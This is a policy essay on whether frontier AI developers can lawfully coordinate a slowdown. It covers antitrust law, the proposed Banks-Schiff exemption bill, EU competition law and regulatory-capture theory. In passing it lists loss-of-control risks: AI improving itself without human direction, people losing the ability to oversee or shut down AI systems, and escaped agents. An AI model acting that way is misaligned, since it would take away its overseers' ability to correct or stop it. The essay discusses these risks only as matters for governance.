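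Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

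The G20's big advantage over OpenAI's network of safety institutes is that China is a member. But its declarations do not bind its members, and nothing on Burnham's list limits the speed of AI development. The principle of human control could become such a limit. If governments agreed that no AI system may build its successor without people directing the work, they would ban the most dangerous form of self-improvement, and they would then need inspectors to check compliance.

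### Choosing a slow venue on purpose

Skeptics suspect that a company calling for a global solution wants to delay limits on AI. The history of nuclear agreements gives this suspicion some support, because they took years to establish. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA wasn't created until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Amodei was worried in September about what AI agents might do within six to twelve months. A company that wanted to avoid limits for the next few years could call for a treaty with little risk of getting one in that time.

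A company's support for global rules doesn't prove that it is trying to delay regulation. Airlines and chemical makers have also favored global rules, and a company that competes worldwide has ordinary reasons to prefer one rulebook. Delay is a more likely motive if the company opposes national rules until a treaty exists, or says that its own country must not act before China does. It is less likely if the company accepts national rules in the meantime, especially rules that would burden it.

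Amodei passes this test. His November proposals for a national law, including the waiting period, do not depend on a deal with China. His rule about the American lead does postpone part of the slowdown, because any slowdown longer than the lead has to wait for an agreement. But the rule only limits how far the United States should go alone, and he wants the country to start now.

OpenAI's record varies with the type of rule. On testing, audits and reporting, the company's own texts contradict the suspicion, because it did not ask anyone to wait for a treaty. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned and endorsed four more California bills in the meantime, including one to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. He hoped that states would converge on a common baseline that Congress could later adopt. He also argued that the United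 States must establish credible standards at home if it is to lead abroad, which puts national rules first. In its June *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, but only once Congress had passed a comprehensive framework.

The suspicion is better supported on speed. Lehane left that question to global standards, and twelve days later OpenAI proposed global standards that could not require anyone to slow or stop. In OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on capability. They also observed that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. If that is right, countries will not accept such limits without a binding deal, and OpenAI has stopped asking for a body that could enforce one.

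OpenAI may believe that a national speed limit would give China the lead. But a waiting period shorter than the American lead would not do that, and OpenAI could support one while it worked on an international agreement. It will have to say whether it supports such a period when the new Congress takes up AI legislation in 2027.

Hassabis has not insisted on international rules before national ones either. He backed Amodei's direction in September, and his standards body could start in the United States alone. His answer in Davos comes closer to postponement, since a pause that requires every company and country to join will probably never begin. But he was answering a hypothetical question about a full pause, and he has been willing to discuss a slower pace under less demanding conditions.

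Zuckerberg argues that American companies should keep releasing their models because of foreign competition. Anyone who thinks this competition is the main obstacle to a slowdown has a reason to want talks with China, so his warnings would be more convincing if he had also called for such talks.

The clearest example of putting international agreement first comes from the British government. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could put legal duties on a frontier developer before the G20 reaches an agreement. Waiting would be easier to defend in a country with no leading developer, because its own law would change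 little.

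## Does antitrust law stop the developers from agreeing?

An agreement among developers would be quicker to reach than a treaty, but it might be illegal. The two companies that have offered to make one disagree about the law. Amodei thinks that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman says OpenAI won't wait for one. They may both be right, but about different kinds of agreement, because American law treats sharing a warning about hackers very differently from promising a rival that you will build a less capable model.

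### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, since a baker who promises one customer the last loaf can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore held since 1911 that the section forbids only unreasonable restraints.

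It also applies only to agreements. A company that slows down alone cannot violate section 1, and neither do several companies that slow down at the same time for their own reasons. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a case against regional telephone companies because the plaintiffs had shown only that the companies behaved alike. But an agreement doesn't have to be signed. In 1939 the Court upheld a finding of conspiracy against film distributors that had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, knew the others had received it, and did what it asked.

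Public offers of restraint fall between these cases. Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so. If a rival slowed down and Anthropic followed, a plaintiff could call Anthropic's statement an invitation and the rival's slowdown an acceptance. The slowdown pact alleged in the lawsuit against four developers is harder to prove, because executives mostly expressed opinions in September. Musk's comment that "Dario is right" shows that he shared Amodei's opinion, but not that the two agreed to do anything.

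Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court must choose how to judge it. Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or cut output. Defendants can't justify such an agreement by showing they had a good reason for it.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the result often depends on which test the court applies.

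Company lawyers are so careful because of the penalties. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for its executives. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. If a joint delay cost customers $2 billion, they could claim $6 billion and collect all of it from one developer.

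That loss would be hard to prove because customers would have to estimate how good the delayed models would have been. But a plaintiff who only wants a court to stop the agreement doesn't need to put a figure on the loss.

### The carmakers and the engineers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of having agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing air pollution controls. According to the complaint, they pooled their patents, agreed that no company would announce a new device before the others, and set common dates to start installing the devices.

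The government's account of what happened in California is especially relevant to a slowdown, because firms outside the carmakers' agreement revealed how fast its members could move. The government said that in 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell the state that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices made by outside firms, the carmakers had their own ready for the 1966 models.

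The case ended later in 1969 with a settlement. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing, but they accepted a ban on such agreements and had to license the pooled patents for free. Since no judge ruled on whether they had broken the law, the case is a weak precedent. But it does show that the government can treat an agreement about the speed of innovation as an antitrust violation even if nobody has fixed a price.

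A developer's lawyer would point out that the carmakers allegedly held back a safety device, whereas developers who agreed to cap capabilities would be holding back something dangerous. That difference is important, but it is less reassuring for a shared safety standard. If the developers agreed that none of them would adopt stronger monitoring until all were ready, they would be doing much the same thing as the carmakers allegedly did.

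The Supreme Court considered a safety argument directly in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing bids. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do hasty work, leaving the public with dangerous buildings and bridges.

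The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if companies make them badly, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law. Anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry has to persuade Congress to change the law.

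Developers who want to slow down together make almost the same argument as the engineers did. They say that competition forces each of them to move faster than is safe. Even if a court believed them, it might conclude that it had no authority to act on that belief.

The developers would have one helpful precedent. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT fought the case. In 1993 an appeals court ordered a fuller trial that would consider the agreement's social benefits, including the wider choice it gave poorer students. Developers could similarly argue that a joint delay gives customers something they want and could not otherwise buy, a model that its maker had time to test. This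 argument might justify a short delay, but it seems unlikely to justify a long cap on the quality of every developer's main product.

### From shared warnings to a shared cap

Cooperation on AI safety ranges from exchanging warnings to limiting how capable models become. The more it restricts what developers build or sell, the greater the antitrust risk.

| | How a court would probably judge it | What would increase the risk | Legal risk |
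|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threat data** | By its effects | Including prices or release plans; agreeing to cut off a customer | Low |
| **Common tests** | By their effects | A test that shuts out rivals; a promise not to release models that fail it | Low |
| **Joint release delay** | Possibly outright | No specific flaw to fix; no end date | Substantial |
| **Joint cap on capability growth** | Quite possibly outright | A long duration; members that together lead the market | High |

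In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that it should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, such as data about attacks. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security, presumes that some sharing of information about AI risks is already legal too. However, the two agencies have issued no such statement about AI, and in late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines, issued in 2000, on how competitors may work together.

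Developers have been cautious even where cooperation would help them commercially. Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the group's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect this. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to stop it. He had a reason to stress the problem, since he was speaking for an industry that wants legal protection. But the members were losing money and part of their lead by not cooperating, which suggests that their lawyers' fears are real.

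Common tests also carry fairly little antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court said that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them on their merits and the process keeps interested companies from biasing the result. The Court ruled against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring that, along with other steel companies, had filled a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product.

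A standards body for AI could reduce the antitrust risk by including outside experts and small developers, and by letting each company decide how to respond to a bad test result. If the members promised one another not to release any model that failed, the shared test would in effect become a joint delay on releases.

Agreeing to that kind of delay could resemble an agreement to cut output, which courts may condemn outright, as Just Security explains. Its example has little to do with profit. Under an executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Suppose several companies would like to allow 90 days, but none wants to lose two months of sales to the others. They could agree on 90 days together, but their lawyers would probably tell them not to. Even under the more lenient test, according to the article, safety justifications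 for such agreements "do not fare well".

A short delay is more likely to survive an antitrust challenge if it is part of a larger project that is clearly legal. Suppose three developers find that the same flaw lets strangers take control of their models, and agree to hold back the affected features for two weeks while they repair it. They would be cooperating on a repair, and the delay would serve only to make the repair work. They could not make that argument for a general agreement to release new models no more than once a year.

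A cap on capability growth goes further, because its members would agree to make their products worse than they could be. Nobody has tried this kind of agreement, so a court might hesitate to condemn it outright and apply the lenient test instead. The developers would struggle under that test too. A plaintiff could easily prove that a cap limits competition, since that is its purpose, and the Professional Engineers ruling would make it hard to justify the cap on safety grounds.

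### How the law favors some venues

Antitrust law gives companies much more freedom to lobby together for a restriction than to agree on one among themselves. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for a group of railroads that had run a publicity campaign for laws to hold back trucking companies. It held that joint efforts to influence legislation do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies want the law to hurt a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore jointly draft a bill that limits training and lobby for it. If Congress passes it, each company slows down because the law requires it, and they don't need an agreement with each other.

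They could not slow down together to put pressure on Congress, though. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the lawyers had broken antitrust law. They were free to campaign for higher pay, but not to withhold their services together to get it. A joint pause meant to last until Congress passed an AI law would have the same problem.

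The White House accord of 29 September doesn't remove the antitrust risk either. The signatories agreed, with the president's approval, to meet regularly to develop standards, but an official cannot suspend the Sherman Act by approving of a meeting. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices. The companies said that federal officials had known about it, but the Court held that even tacit approval from officials would not have protected them. A future administration or a private plaintiff could still sue the AI companies over conduct that Trump had praised.

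A state government has more power to protect an agreement than the president does. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California program under which growers limited how many raisins they put on the market. The growers would probably have broken the Sherman Act if they had done this on their own, but the Court held that Congress had not meant the Act to restrain the states. Later rulings protect such an agreement only if the state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do.

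In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that states can use this power to let AI developers coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. California is the obvious candidate because most of the leading developers are based there, much as it grew nearly all the country's raisins in 1943 and sold most of them outside the state.

For the state's supervision to be real, officials must review the substance of the companies' decisions and be able to change them. A board run by people from the industry doesn't count as the state, so California would need staff who could judge whether a proposed cap made sense. This makes the arrangement more like regulation than a private pact, which is probably good. But the companies would still be exposed to foreign law, and Congress could override the arrangement.

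A hostile administration could also open antitrust investigations into companies that cooperate with a state. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California on emissions limits stricter than the federal government wanted. It closed the case without action early the next year, after the companies had spent months under investigation.

Other federal procedures offer partial protection. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These procedures often take months, and a favorable answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

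The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge them by their effects on competition, and a venture that has notified the government and loses a lawsuit pays only the plaintiff's actual losses rather than three times as much. Two developers could use the Act to run a joint alignment laboratory. But the Act was written to encourage research, and a slowdown would consist mostly of restrictions on what members study outside the venture, which the Act generally doesn't protect.

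Of existing federal laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to allowing developers to agree on a slowdown. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors when national defense requires one, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries of scarce equipment. The procedure could in principle cover a joint limit on dangerous AI training, but only if the Trump administration wanted one.

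Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow developers to do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This holds for research, testing and warnings, but every existing route to a cap on capabilities needs a government willing to supervise or sponsor the cap.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill covers

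A bill already before Congress when Amodei asked for a waiver would create a new route. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 23 July 2026, and Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a matching bill in the House. Its sponsors presented it mainly as a defense against China. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Banks said American companies must be able to "collaboratively defend against our adversaries".

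The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies. They could exchange information and assistance about specified risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI to reduce those risks. The bill would therefore permit companies to agree on a slowdown, although it doesn't use that word.

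The agreement would have to address at least one of six risks:

1. China or another listed adversary steals, distills, weaponizes or secretly develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health and safety.
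4. People substantially lose the ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system.
5. AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
6. An AI system is open to unauthorized access that could lead to one of those dangers or benefit an adversary.

Most of the slowdown designs developers have discussed could fit this list. A joint waiting period before using a new model for AI research would address self-improvement, and a capability threshold could address weapons or loss of control. But an agreement to give workers time to find new jobs would not qualify, and neither would one that only gave society time to adapt, one of the reasons Altman has given for a slower pace.

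Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the risk and the proposed limits, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department could not make the notice public, so customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to hold back a product. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

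The main protection against abuse is a test of purpose. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action had any other purpose. That could be hard for companies that gain from a slowdown. Amodei wrote that developers could take extra time together "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an opposing lawyer would read that sentence to a jury.

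A conditional antitrust exemption can lead to expensive lawsuits. After the MIT case, Congress let universities agree on formulas for financial aid as long as they ignored applicants' wealth when deciding whom to admit. Students sued 17 universities in 2022, claiming that some had favored wealthy applicants and that the whole group had therefore lost its protection. Twelve of the universities later agreed to pay about $320 million in total, without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers with a similar exemption would face the same kind of dispute over whether each member had acted for the permitted reasons.

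The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. A court might find that a delay increased those risks if it let a Chinese developer take the lead. This gives a skeptical administration a way to end a slowdown, although it would have to persuade a judge.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct the bill would not protect. But the bill's clause excluding such conduct refers only to the sharing of information and assistance, not to agreements on delay. A court would probably still reject a price-fixing scheme presented as a delay, since its purpose would not be safety. Congress could remove the doubt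 by extending the clause to agreements on delay.

Google supports the bill, according to the same summary. This is some evidence that Anthropic isn't the only developer that wants legal protection, though Google may care more about stopping distillation than about slowing down.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

On 18 June, weeks before the bill appeared, Latta offered a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which was apparently meant for the annual defense bill. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general. They would have lost their protection if either of them decided that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", whereas the July bill leaves those judgments to a court.

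The amendment would also have protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill expressly protects agreements to delay. Companies that rely on an exemption need it to be that explicit, because a plaintiff would otherwise argue that it lets them discuss a delay but not carry one out.

In the Senate, supporters got a narrow exemption into the defense bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so proposals are often attached to it to avoid a separate vote. The attempt attracted little attention until Amodei's September essay made the subject controversial. No exemption had become law by early December. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee in July (PolicySoup, 2026, *S. 5105 (119th)*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets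 in January will have to be reintroduced.

### "All of my alarm bells go off"

The head of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, is suspicious of requests like Amodei's. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers to new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

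The administration later used a blunter phrase, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Law360 also reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, so the request went beyond Amodei's essay.

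Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether an exemption is necessary. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down with its rivals would need the same permission as a cartel. Anthropic was already asking regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2023, when it was far from leading the industry and three years before Amodei proposed a slowdown. This makes it less likely that the company invented its antitrust worries in 2026 to protect its position.

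Ferguson also said that Trump would set AI policy for the federal government. This makes an informal assurance from the agencies less valuable, because a company would be relying on the president not changing his mind as well as on the agencies' legal opinion. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, said in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that people should take the commission's investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", since the chairman had said that only Trump decides what the agency does. She wants Congress to legislate.

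### Lawyers for and against an exemption

The main arguments for an exemption are speed and certainty. A Just Security article argues that researchers who find a dangerous flaw need to call their counterparts at another company the same day, and that no company lawyer can approve the call under current law. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, but customers and states could still sue. In cybersecurity, the agencies issued a reassuring statement in April 2014, but many companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

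The article was written by advocates who had drafted their own proposal and whose organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors. The article's precedent, a 2015 law, supports only half of the bill. That law protects sharing information about cyber threats and helping to deal with them, but it does not let software companies agree to release fewer products. The clause on joint delay is therefore new and deserves more scrutiny than the article gives it.

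Roll Call reports that a long-term renewal of even the 2015 law has stalled in Congress, partly because of political objections. If developers relied on a temporary exemption to agree on a slowdown, their agreement could become illegal the day the exemption expired.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes any immunity. She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a cartel could escape the pressure of liability. She writes that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She wants victims and whistleblowers to have stronger rights to sue, and she wants many enforcers instead of one federal agency that the industry could capture.

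Teachout is right that developers rarely need immunity to share warnings and test results. Her point about liability also has some merit. Juries often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so developers that agreed on weak precautions could make those precautions look normal. But the Banks-Schiff bill would not protect anyone from a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. And lawsuits by victims don't help a company that wants to slow down but fears that its rivals will not.

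*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most antitrust specialists who answered a November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted the agencies to give guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one respondent who recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that Congress would write a rule that soon became obsolete.

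Guidance makes sense for the kinds of cooperation that are probably legal already. A nervous lawyer could learn from it that researchers may warn each other about a flaw or develop a common test, but it can't provide the same assurance about a joint cap. One specialist pointed out that the Professional Engineers ruling arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, guidance, the compromise most of the specialists prefer, would not cover the agreement on pace that started the dispute.

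### European law

An American exemption would not protect the developers in Europe, where they all have customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in a case similar to the earlier one against American carmakers. The two companies and Daimler had developed systems to clean diesel exhaust, then agreed not to compete by cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

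European law has a more flexible exception. An agreement can be legal if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how agreements on environmental goals can meet these conditions. Developers could argue that a safer model also benefits consumers. But they would be asking the Commission to accept slower technical progress under an exception meant mainly to reward such progress, so they would want its opinion before they started.

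### Which slowdowns are legally risky

A company faces no antitrust risk when it decides on its own to slow down. Anthropic postponed pretraining and OpenAI paused its training without needing anyone's permission. A company can publish its reasons and hope that others copy it, but it should not discuss its plans with them privately.

Embedded evaluators also pose little antitrust risk if each developer chooses and admits its own. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company must make sure METR doesn't tell it when the other plans to train or release a model. A court could treat an evaluator that passed such plans between developers as the go-between in a conspiracy. But an agreement on pace would require developers to share some of this information, because each would need to know whether the others were complying.

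The serious antitrust risk begins when competitors promise each other to wait. A shared waiting period, a cap on computing power and a capability threshold would all limit what the competitors can develop, even if they called the limit a safety standard. The shared limits on capability that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November would be hard to defend if developers agreed on them among themselves. Those limits would raise no antitrust problem if Congress imposed them, and little problem if a state imposed and properly supervised them.

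Antitrust law gives Amodei a good reason to want government support for a joint slowdown. But it gives no company a reason to oppose a national law, and it doesn't explain why one company prefers a federal standard that overrides state laws while another wants states to be free to go further.

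## Would a slowdown protect the companies in front?

For more than fifty years, economists have studied the motive Ferguson suspected, a wish to keep out new competitors. They have shown how a company can gain from a rule that also costs it money. Their theories help distinguish the kinds of slowdown that would protect the leading developers from those that would end their lead.

### Why companies ask for rules

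In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", although many people assumed then, as they do now, that its purpose is to protect the public. He listed four favors that industries can get from governments: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. A powerful industry will usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new companies to share the money. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

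Industries win these favors because a few companies collect the gains while millions of people share the losses. A company that could make millions from a rule will pay for lobbyists, but a customer who could lose a few dollars won't read the bill. Stigler tested this idea on state weight limits for trucks, which railroads wanted to keep low. States set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads had less to fear from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances.

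Critics have found many regulations that do not fit Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. In a 2021 ProMarket debate on his legacy, a contributor suggested how Stigler might have replied. He could have said that he was offering a model, and that the counterexamples don't invalidate the strong examples, such as licensing rules for barbers and thousands of other jobs. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it means that an industry's support for a particular rule isn't enough to show capture.

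Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a more specific mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that cuts prices to hurt a competitor has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. If it can raise the competitor's costs instead, it can profit at once, even if the competitor survives. It might do this through exclusive deals with suppliers or by supporting a regulation. The company will gain from a costly regulation if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leader's cost per subscription and $4 to a rival's. If the rival then raises its prices, and the leader can charge $3 more without losing subscribers, the leader earns an extra $2 per subscription.

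Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983, added a political explanation. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet, and a politician could please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. Yandle's theory draws attention to the details of a rule, because the two groups want different ones. Bootleggers want a law against selling alcohol on Sundays but would oppose one that stopped people from drinking it.

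The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023, casting worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. But a chief executive can be both. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the world would be best served if their own company won, and that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. On this view, asking whether they are sincere or selfish is a poor way to predict what they will do, because each thinks that what is good for their company is good for everyone else.

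O'Callahan (2026) writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed the July letter because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing to believe that the danger is real. He may be right about the other employees who signed, but their companies could still profit from a slowdown, just as bootleggers profited from alcohol bans that Baptists sincerely supported.

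### What would count as proof

Engstrom (2013) complains that people use the idea of capture too loosely. To say that an industry has diverted a policy from the public interest, a critic must first know what policy the public interest required, but people can defend "virtually any policy" as good for the public.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can challenge. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted, that the industry deliberately worked for that change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

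One of the book's cases shows why the standard is so demanding. Capture theorists had blamed established broadcasters for the failure to open more of the radio spectrum to new stations, but New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes a much more complicated history. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies. The broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. An industry may therefore benefit from a rule that its lobbying did little to bring about.

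Carpenter also uses the term "corrosive capture" for when an industry gets rules weakened or removed. A ProMarket article similarly argues that companies that fight off limits on their profits may also benefit from a kind of capture. This wider meaning is relevant because critics have mostly applied the word to Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta and Nvidia also have a commercial interest in the outcome they prefer.

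The best-known study of capture in American AI policy supports using the word in its wider sense. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, and 13 said they do so through advocacy. The study reports the experts' views and does not measure how much influence companies had. A slowdown could still raise the concern about overemphasized goals, since a law that focused on escaped agents might not address the leading companies' market power.

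Companies may also influence a regulator without lobbying it. Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon argue that control over information and digital infrastructure gives AI companies a privileged ability to shape the law, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026). An agency deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold would depend on the developer for access to the model and probably for help understanding it, and the biggest developers would have the most knowledge to offer.

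### Illustration 1: a compliance cost of $50 million

Suppose a national law requires every developer to admit evaluators, secure its models and document its training, and that complying costs each developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any fixed cost.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual revenue** | $50 billion | $500 million |
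| **Compliance cost** | $50 million | $50 million |
| **Share of revenue** | 0.1% | 10% |

The law treats both companies identically, but the cost relative to revenue is a hundred times larger for the small developer. The large developer would barely notice it. For the small one, $50 million would pay 125 researchers at the $400,000 that Karpf saw Anthropic offering for entry-level jobs.

A fixed cost works somewhat differently from the subscription example. It adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, so the small company has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The large company gains mainly if the small one leaves the market or a new company decides not to enter it. A rule that leaves every competitor in business may therefore help the leader very little.

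Legislators can also change who bears the cost. They could have an agency do the testing and charge each developer a fee of 0.2% of its revenue. The large developer would then pay $100 million and the small one $1 million, which is slightly more in total than the two flat payments.

Another option is to exempt small developers. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a law with the same cutoff cost $50 million to comply with, a developer just above the cutoff would pay about a tenth of its revenue, while one just below it would pay nothing. SB 53's duties probably cost far less than that, and a more expensive law could avoid the jump by phasing in its duties as revenue rises.

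Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, reached a valuation of about $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product. A company like that could fund a very large training run and still be exempt under a revenue test. A test based on the cost of training would cover it, but would also cover some of the ambitious newcomers the exemption was meant to help.

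*Ninety-five theses on AI* offers a stronger reply to worries about compliance costs, which is that safety testing for training runs of $100 million or more is not "a meaningful barrier to entry relative to the cost of compute". This is convincing when testing costs a few million dollars. Testing that cost $50 million would add 50% to the cost of a $100 million run, but only 1% to the cost of a $5 billion one. Mills notes that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already keep most startups away from the frontier. Most small developers therefore could not build the models that a slowdown is meant to restrict, even without the cost of testing.

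### Illustration 2: a follower one year behind

Compliance costs affect which companies can keep competing, but a slowdown also changes how fast those companies improve. Suppose a leader and a follower improve at the same speed, with the follower one year behind. If a year of progress at today's speed counts as one point, the leader might have 10 points and the follower 9.

| Rule | Leader after one year | Follower after one year | What happens to the lead |
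|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 11 | 10 | It stays at one year |
| Only the leader stops | 10 | 10 | It disappears after one year |
| Every company stops at 10.5 points | 10.5 | 10 | It disappears after 18 months |
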